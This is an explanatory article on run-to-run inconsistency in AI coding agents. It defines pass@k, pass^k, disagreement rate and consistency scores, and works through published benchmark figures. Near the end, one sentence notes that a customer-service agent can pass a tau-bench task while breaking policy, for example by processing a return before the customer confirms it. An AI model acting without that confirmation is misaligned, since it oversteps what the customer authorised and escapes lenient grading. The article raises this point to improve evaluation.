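# Run-to-run inconsistency of AI coding agents and the pass^k metric

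## What it means for a coding agent to be inconsistent

An AI coding agent, such as Claude Code or Codex, is a program that uses a large language model to read the files in a code repository, run commands and edit code. An agent given the same task twice, under the same settings, may produce a working fix the first time and a broken one the second. Engineers call this run-to-run inconsistency. It matters to anyone who ranks agents by their benchmark scores or gives them work.

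### The agent loop

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step, the model computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands, and the software turns those scores into probabilities. A procedure called the decoder then picks one token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats with the longer text. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) call this the token loop in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why agents vary. In a coding agent, the token loop runs inside a larger loop called the agent loop.

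The larger loop exists because a model on its own can only produce text. A second program, the harness (some papers say "scaffold"), supplies the model with tools, manages its input and controls when the work ends. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this process in Codex CLI, OpenAI's agent for a programmer's own machine. The harness first assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of available tools, a note on the working directory and the user's request. The model replies with either a final message or a tool call, such as a request to run `cat README.md`. If the reply is a tool call, the harness executes it, appends the call and its output to the prompt, and queries the model again. This repeats, sometimes for hundreds of tool calls, until the model replies with a message and no further call. Everything available to the model at a given moment is called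 its context. The context has a maximum length, so Codex replaces a very long history with a shorter version.

SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics, had a bug that made its function `kernS` crash on the input `(2*x)/(x-1)` because one line read a variable that no earlier line had set. An agent given this bug report might search the repository for `kernS`, open the file, change the function, try the failing input again and stop. The model writes each action as text, and each result goes back into the context, where it affects every later token. A difference of a few characters, which in a chat reply usually changes only the wording, can therefore change which command the agent runs.

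A *run* (or trial) is one complete attempt of this kind by an agent at one task, from a fresh start. The *trajectory* is the full sequence of model text, tool calls and tool results in that run. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, write it as a formula. If $P$ is the opening prompt, $G_k$ the model's output at step $k$ and $R_k$ the result that comes back, then a run of $K$ steps has the trajectory

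$$\tau = (P,\; G_1, R_1,\; \ldots,\; G_K, R_K),$$

with each piece of text joined to the end of the one before it. The formula holds for harnesses that only ever add to the context. They also define an agent as a pair, one model in one harness, so the same model in a different harness counts as a different agent.

### SWE-bench Verified and the per-task success rate

Coding agents' runs have usually been judged on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented as a cleaned-up version of an older benchmark. Each task is a real issue, meaning a bug report or a request for a change, from one of 12 open-source Python projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. The agent gets the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, but not the tests that will grade it. Some of these tests fail on the old code and pass once the problem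 is fixed. Others pass both before and after the fix, and catch changes that break something else. A run succeeds only if all the tests pass. For the SymPy bug, the new test checks that `kernS` returns the right expression for the input that used to crash it.

OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 tasks from the older set, with three developers reviewing each task, and dropped any task in which any of the three saw a serious flaw. It later audited 138 of the remaining tasks, which its o3 model had not solved consistently over 64 independent runs. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that reviewers found material flaws in 59.4 percent of them. One task's tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so a correct fix fails unless the model happens to use that name. Every frontier model OpenAI examined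 could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the issue text, for at least some tasks, which means those tasks were in the models' training data. OpenAI no longer reports scores on SWE-bench Verified.

This makes SWE-bench Verified a poor measure of how good a new agent is. It affects studies of inconsistency less, because they compare an agent with itself on the same tasks and tests. However, an agent that has memorized a fix will probably appear more consistent than it would on unfamiliar code.

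All such studies build on the *per-task success rate*, $p$, which is the probability that a given agent solves a given task in one run. Evaluators can't observe $p$ directly, so they run the task $m$ times, count the successes $c$, and estimate $p$ as $c/m$. The rate depends on the task as much as on the agent. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that succeeds 90 percent of the time on one task and 50 percent on another.

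A benchmark score averages $p$ over all the tasks, so it doesn't show how consistent an agent is on each one. Suppose two agents each score 50 percent on a hundred tasks. One solves the same fifty tasks every time and never solves the others, so its results are entirely predictable. The other solves every task half the time, so its result on any given task is a coin toss.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures this difference by computing $(2\hat p - 1)^2$ for each task, where $\hat p$ is the estimated success rate, and averaging over tasks. The value for a task is 1 when all runs end the same way, 0.64 when nine in ten succeed, and 0 when half do. An agent that fails every time also gets a 1, so a high score doesn't show that an agent is good. An agent can even become less consistent by this measure as it improves, for instance when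 it goes from never solving a task to solving it occasionally.

### What "identical" covers

Researchers call runs identical when they share the same task, prompt, model name, harness and settings. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) controlled more conditions than most. They ran six pairings of agent and model 52 times each on a single task, keeping the data, prompt, computing budget, machine type and number of simultaneous runs fixed. They also pinned the version of every agent and gave each run its own container, an isolated environment in which nothing carried over from earlier runs.

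The experimenters could not pin the model itself because they used a hosted service, where the build behind a model name, the server load and the routing of requests can change at any time. They point out that no team using a hosted model can prevent this. "Identical" therefore describes everything the experimenters control, and the remaining variation comes from the whole deployed system, not just the model.

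Hydari and Iqbal show that a model produces the same output, token for token, if its weights, the context, the decoder, the numerical environment and the state of the random-number generator are all the same. They demonstrate this with two copies of GPT-2, a small early language model, on an ordinary processor with matching random seeds. A working coding agent almost never meets those conditions, and its runs can differ for four reasons. First, if the temperature setting is above zero, the decoder draws each token at random from the model's probabilities. Second, the servers that compute those probabilities may do the arithmetic slightly differently from one request to the next, which can change a token even when the decoder makes no random draw. Third, a coding run is long and each step depends on all the earlier ones, so a small early difference can grow. Fourth, the environment around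 the model, including software packages, network services, the harness and the grading tests, may respond differently to the same action.

### Outcome, quality and path

A rerun can change the outcome, the quality of the delivered code, or the steps the agent takes, and each can vary separately.

The outcome of a run is pass or fail. If two runs have different outcomes, they delivered different code, unless the tests themselves are unstable. Runs that deliver different code can still have the same outcome. On the SymPy bug, for example, one run might move the offending line to a place where the variable always has a value, while another might give the variable a value earlier in the function, and both could pass.

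Pass-or-fail grading ignores differences between passing solutions. Anthropic notes that teams often add a second kind of grading for this reason, such as automatic checks of code quality or a language model that scores the code against written criteria. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka chose a task with no pass mark. The agent is given a working program that trains a model to predict whether a flight will leave at least 15 minutes late, and must edit it to improve the predictions. The score is the chance that the trained model ranks a late flight above a punctual one, measured on a million flights the agent never sees. The starting program scores 0.7148. One run may raise that a little and another a lot, but both would pass a test of whether the program works. When the researchers retrained finished programs that had followed the task's data rules, the scores they checked changed by only about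 0.0002, so the differences between runs come almost entirely from what the agents wrote rather than from the scoring.

The path, or trajectory, includes which files the agent opened, what it tried and in what order, how long it took and what it cost. Rabanser and colleagues compare the paths of two runs by how often each type of action occurs and by the order of the actions. They found that agents chose a similar mix of actions from run to run but varied more in the order. Their tasks were general research questions and simulated customer service, so the finding may not carry over to code.

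In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) reports scores that varied little between runs on a small set of coding tasks, but warns against reading them as proof that the agent behaves consistently, since a fixed test suite gives the same score to very different trajectories. A team that pays by the token, or has to audit what an agent did, may care about the trajectory even when every run passes.

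### Inconsistency and sensitivity to wording

An agent may also give different results when someone rephrases the request. This sensitivity to wording is a different property from inconsistency, though people often confuse the two. Rabanser and colleagues distinguish consistency, which is how similar the results are under identical conditions, from robustness, which is how well performance holds up when conditions change. They measure inconsistency by repeating the same input five times. To measure sensitivity to wording, they have another model write five paraphrases of each task that keep its meaning, then compare the success rate on the paraphrases with the success rate on the original.

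Run-to-run inconsistency and sensitivity to wording can each occur without the other. A fully deterministic agent would give the same result every time for a given prompt, but it might succeed on "cancel my subscription" and fail on "end my plan". An agent that solves a task half the time under every wording is insensitive to wording but about as inconsistent as an agent can be.

In daily use, the effect of wording is easy to confuse with run-to-run variation. Programmers often reword a failed request before trying again, and if the second attempt works, the new wording may not be the reason. If the old wording succeeds half the time, repeating it would have worked half the time too. Telling the two explanations apart requires running each wording several times. Jarmak recommends measuring the effect of wording on the system and tasks at hand, because the large effects in the literature come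 mostly from classification tasks and are weak evidence about agents that work through many steps.

### What one run tells an operator

A single result is weak evidence of how reliably an agent can solve a task, whether the agent succeeds or fails. An agent that solves a task in 30% of runs has a 30% chance of succeeding on its first run, and nothing about that success shows that it was lucky. Jarmak describes the usual situation, in which the tests pass, a reviewer looks over a compact change, and nothing on record shows whether another run would have produced the same result.

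Failures in a single run can also mislead, because an agent may fail tasks it can usually do. If an agent has a 90 percent chance of success on each of 500 tasks, it will fail about 50 in one pass through the benchmark and about 50 in a second, but on average only five tasks will fail both times. Jarmak saw a smaller example of this with her own evaluation tool. One configuration appeared to beat another by 0.054, largely because one unusually low score gave it a 0.300 lead on a single task. When she ran everything three more times, the overall lead shrank to 0.0035, and the two configurations tied at 0.800 on that task in every repeat.

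When a frontier model fails a task in every one of many runs, the most likely explanation is that the task is broken, according to Anthropic. It advises developers to check the instructions and the grader before blaming the agent.

How much inconsistency an operator can tolerate depends on how the agent's output is used. Rabanser and colleagues contrast an assistant, whose work a person reviews before it takes effect, with an unattended system, whose output is final. An agent that succeeds nine times in ten and fails unpredictably the rest of the time may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as an unattended system. Pass@k, the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, suits an operator who can check several attempts and keep a good one. If every run needs to work, the appropriate measure is pass^k, the probability that all k runs succeed.

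## How pass@k and pass^k are defined and calculated

Pass@k and pass^k (pronounced "pass hat k") extend the per-task success rate $p$ from one run to k runs. Pass@k is the probability that at least one run succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. Evaluators calculate both metrics for each task, then average them over the benchmark. When k is 1, both equal the ordinary benchmark score, pass@1. As k grows, pass@k rises and pass^k falls, and the gap between them depends on how often an agent's runs on the same task disagree.

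### Where the two metrics came from

Pass@k came from research on code generation, in which a model writes a short program in one go, without tools. *SPoC* (Kulal et al., 2019) evaluated a system that translated pseudocode into C++, and counted a problem as solved if any of the system's k candidate programs passed the tests. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen et al., 2021), from OpenAI, adopted the measure and introduced the estimator that is now standard. Pass@k suits work in which tests can identify a successful attempt. For example, a programmer with a test suite can have a model write ten programs, run them all and keep one that passes, losing only the computing time spent on the failures.

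In customer service, however, an agent that cancels the wrong flight has done harm, even if it would have cancelled the right one in another run. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025) proposed pass^k for this kind of work, where an agent has one chance to serve each customer and a company needs it to succeed consistently across millions of conversations. The benchmark, which the company Sierra first released in 2024, simulates customer service for a shop and an airline.

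In each task, a language model plays a customer and follows a written instruction that the agent never sees. The agent has a policy document and tools for reading and changing the company's database. In one instruction, a customer named Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and also exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one, she prefers whichever saves more money, but she wants to know both amounts. The instruction also describes her as "in debt and sad today, but very brief".

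A program grades the conversation by comparing the database at the end with the single correct final state, in which the only change is the return of the bottle. It also checks that the agent's messages contain the two amounts, 54.04 and 41.64. The conversation can otherwise take any course. This grading method works only if each instruction leads to exactly one correct outcome, so the designers ran every retail task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and checked the tasks with few or no successes for ambiguities.

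GPT-4o, the best of the 12 models tested, solved 61.2 percent of the 115 retail tasks in an average run. Its pass^8 on the same tasks was below 25 percent. On the airline tasks, which have more complicated rules, it solved 35.2 percent in an average run. These results are for models from 2024, and newer ones do much better.

Part of the fall from 61.2 percent to below 25 is due to the simulated customer. Yao and colleagues set the agent's temperature to 0 but the customer's to 1.0, so the customer phrased things differently in every run. Their pass^8 therefore reflects both run-to-run inconsistency and sensitivity to wording. They intended this, since a real agent has to treat customers with the same request alike however they phrase it. Mistakes by the simulated customer seem to have mattered little: when the researchers reviewed samples of failed airline conversations, they blamed the customer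 for no more than 4 percent. A coding agent that gets the same issue text in every run doesn't face this extra variation, so the size of GPT-4o's drop doesn't show how much a coding agent's score would fall.

### Estimating both metrics from n runs

If the runs of a task are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, all $k$ succeed with probability $p^k$, and all $k$ fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. For a benchmark of $T$ tasks with success rates $p_1, \ldots, p_T$, this gives

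$$\text{pass}^{\wedge}k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t^{\,k}, \qquad \text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[1-(1-p_t)^k\right].$$

Evaluators don't know the success rates, so they have to estimate both quantities from a limited number of runs. The simplest way is to run each task k times and record whether all the runs succeeded, or whether any did. That is correct on average but wasteful, because each task yields only a single yes or no. The standard method uses more runs than k. If a task has $n$ runs, of which $c$ succeed, the estimates for that task are

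$$\widehat{\text{pass}^{\wedge}k} = \binom{c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}, \qquad \widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}.$$

The symbol $\binom{n}{k}$ stands for the number of ways to choose $k$ runs out of $n$. The estimate of pass^k is therefore the share of possible groups of $k$ runs in which every run succeeded, and the estimate of pass@k is the share with at least one success.

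Suppose an agent fixes the SymPy bug in 7 of 10 runs. There are 120 ways to choose a group of three runs from the ten. All three runs succeeded in 35 of these groups, so the estimate of pass^3 is 35/120, or 0.292. Only one group has no successes, so the estimate of pass@3 is 119/120, or 0.992.

These estimates are unbiased, meaning that they are right on average over many repetitions of the experiment. Before the experiment starts, the probability that all three runs in a particular group, such as the first, fourth and ninth, will succeed is $p^3$. The same holds for each of the 120 groups, so the expected share of all-success groups is also $p^3$. The groups overlap, which makes their results correlated, but correlation doesn't change the expected share. The argument for pass@k is the same, with groups of failures in place of groups of successes.

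A tempting shortcut is to estimate $p$ as $c/n$ and raise it to the power k. For the SymPy example this gives $0.7^3 = 0.343$, which is higher than 0.292. The shortcut amounts to drawing three runs from the ten with replacement, so that the same run can come up twice, and a run always agrees with itself. For k = 2 the error has a simple form:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{c}{n}\right)^2\right] = p^2 + \frac{p(1-p)}{n}.$$

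The last term is never negative and shrinks as the number of runs grows. For larger k, the shortcut also overstates pass^k on average, because the curve $x^k$ bends upwards, so an overestimate of $p$ raises the result more than an equal underestimate lowers it. The same shortcut understates pass@k on average.

| Successes in 10 runs | Estimate of pass^3 | Shortcut $(c/n)^3$ | Estimate of pass@3 |
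|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 9 | 0.700 | 0.729 | 1.000 |
| 8 | 0.467 | 0.512 | 1.000 |
| 7 | 0.292 | 0.343 | 0.992 |
| 5 | 0.083 | 0.125 | 0.917 |
| 3 | 0.008 | 0.027 | 0.708 |
| 1 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.300 |

The shortcut overestimates pass^3 on average in this example, even though the 0.343 it gave is the true value if the agent's success rate on the task is exactly 0.7. An evaluator doesn't know the true rate, and ten runs at 0.7 won't always produce seven successes. They will sometimes produce six, for an unbiased estimate of 0.167, and sometimes nine, for an unbiased estimate of 0.700. Averaged over all possible outcomes, the unbiased estimate is 0.343 and the shortcut's is 0.386. The table also shows that a single extra success, from seven to eight, raises the unbiased estimate for that task from 0.292 to 0.467. A benchmark average is steadier because it covers many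 tasks.

An evaluator needs at least k runs of each task to estimate pass^k without bias, because the expected value of anything calculated from n pass-or-fail runs is a polynomial in $p$ of degree n or lower, and $p^k$ has degree k. A team that has run each task five times can report pass^5 but can't get an unbiased estimate of pass^8 from the same data.

Both formulas also assume that runs are independent. If a hosted agent always solves a task on half of all days and never solves it on the others, two runs on randomly chosen days both succeed a quarter of the time, but two runs on the same day both succeed half the time. An evaluator who launches all the runs together may therefore make the agent look more consistent than it will be over a month.

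*Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes code that puts the number of unit tests into the pass@k formula in place of the number of runs. This is a mistake because the unit tests all grade the same code, so they aren't separate attempts. Calculated this way, a single submission that passes 4 of its 10 tests gets a pass@5 of 0.976, and one that passes 2 of 5 gets 1.000, although both have failed their task. In a small trial on five SWE-bench Verified tasks, Jiang and colleagues found that an agent passed 80 percent of the hidden tests on average but solved only one task.

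### Why pass^k is not the score to the power k

Raising an agent's average score to the power k can greatly underestimate pass^k. For GPT-4o on the retail tasks, this gives $0.612^8$, or about 2 percent, but the measured pass^8 was just under 25 percent.

The calculation would be right if the agent had the same success rate on every task, but tasks differ in difficulty, and the easy ones keep pass^k up. Suppose an agent always solves one fifth of the tasks, never solves another fifth, and solves the rest in 69 percent of runs. Its score is 61 percent and its pass^8 is 23 percent, close to GPT-4o's figures, though many other mixes would give similar numbers. The tasks it always solves contribute 20 of those 23 percentage points and would contribute the same 20 at any k, while the contribution from the tasks it sometimes solves shrinks toward zero as k grows.

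If $p$ is an agent's success rate on a task, pass^k is the average of $p^k$ across tasks. It is at least as large as the average success rate raised to the power k, and the two are equal only when every task has the same success rate or k is 1. Pass^k also can't exceed the average success rate itself, since an agent can't succeed in all of k runs more often than in one.

Two agents that both score 70 percent on single attempts can have very different pass^8 and pass@8 scores. Suppose one agent solves the same seven of a benchmark's ten tasks every time and never solves the other three. Its pass^8 and pass@8 are both 70 percent. If the other agent has a 70 percent chance of solving each task on any attempt, its pass^8 is $0.7^8$, or 5.8 percent, and its pass@8 is above 99.9 percent. The first agent is better for an operator who needs eight good results in a row, and the second is better for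 one who can test eight attempts and keep the best.

As k grows without limit, $p^k$ goes to zero for any success rate $p$ below 1. Pass^k therefore falls towards the share of tasks that the agent always solves, while pass@k rises towards the share that it can ever solve. Convergence can be slow, as a task with a success rate of 99 percent still contributes 0.92 to pass^8 and 0.37 to pass^100.

An agent's pass^k is never lower than the share of tasks it always solves, so even a single value gives an upper limit on that share. GPT-4o's pass^8 implies that the share was below a quarter for the retail tasks. More than 36 points of its 61.2 percent score must then have come from tasks that it solved on some runs and failed on others.

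### From the two metrics to a disagreement rate

The difference between pass@k and pass^k has a direct meaning. Pass@k counts every case in which at least one run succeeds, and pass^k counts the cases in which they all do. Subtracting one from the other leaves the cases in which some runs succeed and others fail:

$$\text{pass@}k-\text{pass}^{\wedge}k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[1-p_t^{\,k}-(1-p_t)^k\right].$$

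The gap between pass@k and pass^k is therefore the probability that k runs of a task include both successes and failures, averaged over tasks. In the SymPy example, 35 of the 120 groups of three runs contain only successes and one contains only failures. The other 84 are mixed, so the gap is 84/120, or 0.700, which matches pass@3 (0.992) minus pass^3 (0.292).

For two runs, the gap is what researchers call the disagreement rate, here written $D$. It follows from pass^k alone:

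$$D = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} 2p_t(1-p_t) = 2\left(\text{pass}^{\wedge}1-\text{pass}^{\wedge}2\right).$$

The probability that exactly one of two runs succeeds is twice the difference between pass^1 and pass^2. Pass^1 is the probability that the first run succeeds, and pass^2 is the probability that both do, so the difference is the probability that the first succeeds and the second fails. It is doubled because the reverse order is equally likely. With 7 successes in 10 runs, pass^1 is 0.700, and pass^2 is 0.467 because 21 of the 45 possible pairs of runs are both successes. Twice the difference is also 0.467, which matches a direct count, since another 21 of the 45 pairs contain one success and one failure.

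The disagreement rate is easy to interpret. If it is 15 percent, a user who runs an agent twice on a randomly chosen task has a 15 percent chance of seeing one success and one failure. The rate can't exceed 50 percent, which is the value for an agent that succeeds half the time on every task. The maximum also depends on the agent's score, and an agent that scores 90 percent can't have a disagreement rate above 18 percent. A strong agent therefore tends to have a low disagreement rate simply because it rarely fails.

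### The outcome consistency score

The per-task score of Rabanser and colleagues, $(2\hat p-1)^2$, measures the same thing on a different scale. A run that succeeds with probability $p$ has a variance of $p(1-p)$, which is at its largest, 0.25, when $p$ is one half. They divide the variance by this maximum and subtract the result from 1:

$$1-\frac{p(1-p)}{0.25} = 1-4p(1-p) = (2p-1)^2.$$

Averaging over tasks gives the outcome consistency score. Since the disagreement rate $D$ is the average of $2p(1-p)$, the score equals $1-2D$, or $1-4(\text{pass}^{\wedge}1-\text{pass}^{\wedge}2)$, and can be calculated from pass^1 and pass^2 alone. A disagreement rate of 10 percent gives a score of 0.80, and one of 25 percent gives 0.50.

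In practice it comes out too high, because evaluators have to put the estimated rate $\hat p$ in place of $p$. With $K$ runs per task, the expected value is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(2\hat p-1)^2\right] = (2p-1)^2+\frac{4p(1-p)}{K}.$$

A task that the agent solves exactly half the time should score 0. With five runs it averages 0.20, and with three runs 0.33, because a small number of coin tosses will often all land the same way. To remove this bias, the published score $\hat C$ can be replaced with $(K\hat C-1)/(K-1)$, which is the same as estimating the disagreement rate from pairs of runs. Without this correction, a score from three runs per task shouldn't be compared with one from five.

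The Princeton researchers post their results on a public dashboard, which in June 2026 covered 15 models, the newest from that spring or summer. The dashboard uses the 26 τ-bench airline tasks left after removing those with known errors. According to Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had an accuracy of 79.5 percent and an outcome consistency of 0.829. Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists its predecessor at 60.3 percent and 0.795. Princeton's page for Google's models, *Provider*, lists Gemini 3.1 Pro at 82.1 percent and 0.79.

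These figures can't be compared with GPT-4o's 35.2 percent, because cleaning the task set raises scores by itself. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 52.8 percent on the original 50 tasks and 71.8 percent on the cleaned set. According to the testing company Future AGI, the 2024 repository now has a notice that the original tasks are no longer updated and directs visitors to a successor.

The dashboard doesn't list pass^2, but it can be calculated from the identities. The published figures match three runs of each task, although the paper describes five. For example, GPT-5.5's 79.5 percent is 62 successes in 78 runs. With three runs, any task with mixed results scores 1/9 and every other task scores 1, so a consistency of 0.829 means runs disagreed on 5 of the 26 tasks. The last three columns of the table below are calculated the same way, with the bias removed.

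| Model | Accuracy (pass^1) | Published outcome consistency | Tasks with mixed results, of 26 | Disagreement rate | pass^2 | Corrected consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.1% | 0.79 | 6 | 15.4% | 74.4% | 0.69 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.8% | 0.86 | 4 | 10.3% | 75.6% | 0.79 |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 0.83 | 5 | 12.8% | 73.1% | 0.74 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.8% | 0.66 | 10 | 25.6% | 59.0% | 0.49 |
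| GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 0.80 | 6 | 15.4% | 52.6% | 0.69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.0% | 0.73 | 8 | 20.5% | 48.7% | 0.59 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5% | 0.76 | 7 | 17.9% | 11.5% | 0.64 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro has a higher accuracy than Gemini 3.5 Flash but a lower pass^2. The difference in accuracy is one run in 78 and the difference in consistency is two tasks, so neither is a sound basis for ranking them. Even the best models in the table gave mixed results on 4 to 6 of the 26 tasks in only three attempts. The share of tasks with mixed results equals the gap between pass@3 and pass^3, which ranges from 15 percent for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 38 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Princeton's *Key Findings* calls the gap between pass@k and pass^k substantial for every model on the dashboard.

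The bottom row shows how much the outcome consistency score can credit consistent failure. In Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, this small model from 2024 has an accuracy of 20.5 percent, but its published consistency of 0.761 is higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Its three runs agreed on 19 of the 26 tasks, and it had so few successes in total that it must have failed at least 16 of those 19 every time. GPT-5.5's runs agreed on 21 tasks, and it failed at most three of those.

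This affects how to interpret one of the project's broader conclusions, that smaller models are often as consistent as larger ones or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to approach a task. They may be right, but a model too weak to solve most tasks will also get a high outcome consistency score, so the score alone isn't enough to distinguish between the two explanations. Comparing the models only on tasks that both can sometimes solve would be a better test.

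Older figures from the project need care because they were calculated with a different formula. Princeton's *Methodology*, as it stood in March 2026, divided the variance across a task's runs by $\hat p(1-\hat p)$ instead of 0.25. That quantity is the variance, apart from a small correction for the number of runs, so the ratio was slightly above 1 for every task with mixed results. Subtracting the ratio from 1 gave a negative number, which was rounded up to 0, so a task with four successes in five runs scored the same as a task with three. The old overall score was therefore the share of tasks on which all runs agreed. Readers spotted the mistake and the researchers corrected it.

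The older consistency scores are still useful because 1 minus the share of tasks on which all runs agree estimates the gap between pass@k and pass^k. In Princeton's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, an earlier table of 13 agents, that share ranges from 0.31 to 0.77. Repeated runs of the most consistent agent therefore disagreed on 6 of the 26 tasks, while runs of the least consistent agent, which had an accuracy of 65.4 percent, disagreed on 18.

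### Intraclass correlation

Some researchers prefer a measure from statistics, the intraclass correlation (ICC). The ICC is the share of the total variation in results that comes from differences between tasks, with the rest coming from differences between runs of the same task. *Randomness in AI Benchmarks* (Mustahsan, 2025) plots the ICC for GPT-5 on FRAMES, a question-answering benchmark, to show how it stabilizes as the number of questions and the number of trials per question grow.

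For pass-or-fail results, the ICC also follows from pass^1 and pass^2:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\text{pass}^{\wedge}2-(\text{pass}^{\wedge}1)^2}{\text{pass}^{\wedge}1\,(1-\text{pass}^{\wedge}1)}.$$

The agent that always solves the same seven tasks out of ten has an ICC of 1, and the agent that solves every task 70 percent of the time has an ICC of 0. Unlike the disagreement rate, the ICC accounts for how much disagreement is possible at a given score, so a strong agent can't get a high ICC just by having few failures.

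The ICC also has a drawback, because it depends heavily on how varied the tasks are. An agent that solves every task in 99 percent of runs has an ICC of 0, since none of the variation comes from differences between tasks. Two runs of the same task would still agree 98 percent of the time, and few operators would call the agent unreliable. An agent with an ICC of 0.6 on one benchmark and 0.4 on another may behave the same way on both.

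### What pass^k cannot show

A pass^k score depends on both accuracy and consistency. An agent that always solves a quarter of the tasks and never solves the rest has a pass^8 of 25 percent, and so does one that solves every task in 84 percent of runs. The first agent is perfectly consistent but needs to become more capable, while the second can solve every task but needs to do so more dependably. Publishing pass^1 alongside pass^8 distinguishes them, because the first agent's pass^1 is 25 percent and the second's is 84 percent.

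The ranking of agents by pass^k can change with k. The agent that always solves the same seven tasks out of ten scores 70 percent at every k. An agent that solves each of the ten tasks in 90 percent of runs scores higher up to k = 3, where it has 73 percent, but falls to 66 percent at k = 4. Both rankings are correct, so publishing only one value of k can determine which agent appears better. The choice of k should depend only on the intended use, such as how many times in a row a company needs the agent to succeed.

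The choice of tasks matters as much as the choice of k. Adding ten tasks that no current agent can solve to a ten-task benchmark halves every agent's pass^k and disagreement rate and raises its outcome consistency score, though the agents haven't changed. Any agent will look consistent on a benchmark of mostly very easy and very hard tasks, but erratic on tasks near the limit of its ability. Comparing the pass^k of two agents is reasonable only when both have run the same tasks.

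Faulty graders also affect pass^k, sometimes more than they affect pass^1. If a test rejects every correct solution, the task scores zero at any k. But if a test rejects correct solutions at random, the error grows with k. For example, if a grader randomly rejects one correct solution in twenty, a perfect agent's pass^1 drops to 95 percent and its pass^8 to 66 percent. The evaluator may then blame the agent for variation that comes from the test.

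Lenient graders inflate pass^k. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent on τ-bench can pass a task while breaking the rules, such as by processing a return before the customer has confirmed it, because the final database looks the same either way. An agent that does this in all eight runs gets full marks for that task in pass^8.

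## How often identical runs end differently

In most published measurements, two runs of the same agent on the same task end differently about 20 percent of the time. The rate depends heavily on the agent and the tasks, and ranges from under 2 percent to just over 25 percent.

### Ten runs of SWE-bench Verified

The most detailed figures for bug fixing come from Bjarnason and colleagues, who tested three open-weight (publicly downloadable) models. They ran each model in two harnesses at two temperatures, and each of the twelve combinations attempted all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks ten times, for a total of 60,000 runs.

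Qwen3-32B is a medium-sized general model, and DeepSWE-preview is the same model after further training on coding tasks. Devstral-2 is a larger coding model from the French company Mistral. The researchers built one of the harnesses, the minimal nano-agent, themselves, so none of the models had been trained with it. The other, R2E-Gym, has more features and was used for DeepSWE's coding training. Qwen3-32B and DeepSWE ran on the researchers' own servers, while Devstral-2 ran on Mistral's hosted service. A fault in one harness or one serving system therefore can't explain variation that appears in all of them.

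Over ten runs of the whole benchmark, an agent's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The difference was smallest for Qwen3-32B in nano-agent and largest for Devstral-2 in nano-agent at temperature 0, where scores ranged from 60.6 to 66.6 percent. The run-to-run standard deviation was between 0.7 and 1.8 points.

Results on individual tasks varied far more. The table gives figures for five of the combinations, each at the temperature its developer recommends. The last column is pass@5 minus pass^5.

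| Model | Harness | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass^5 | Mixed results in five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% | 27.1% |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9% | 59.3% | 11.6% | 47.7% |
| DeepSWE | R2E-Gym | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9% | 44.1% | 7.3% | 36.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4% | 29.1% | 6.3% | 22.8% |

Bjarnason and colleagues plot these curves for eleven of their twelve combinations, and the share of tasks with mixed results ranges from 22.0 to 48.7 percent. In their introduction, they give the largest gap between best-case and worst-case performance as 24.9 points. But that is the largest gap between pass@5 and pass@1, which occurs for Devstral-2 in R2E-Gym at temperature 0 (60.3 minus 35.4 percent). The same agent's pass^5 is 11.6 percent, so its best and worst cases differ by 48.7 points.

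A benchmark score can stay within a few points while a large share of the tasks change result, because most of the changes cancel out. If the runs of different tasks are independent, the run-to-run standard deviation of a score over $T$ tasks follows from the disagreement rate $D$:

$$\text{SD} = \frac{1}{T}\sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t(1-p_t)} = \sqrt{\frac{D}{2T}}.$$

With 500 tasks and a disagreement rate of 20 percent, this gives a standard deviation of 1.4 points. About 100 tasks change result between one run and the next, but roughly 50 go from fail to pass and 50 from pass to fail, so the changes mostly cancel out in the score. The twelve standard deviations that Bjarnason and colleagues report imply an average disagreement rate of roughly 20 percent.

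### Newer agents and other kinds of work

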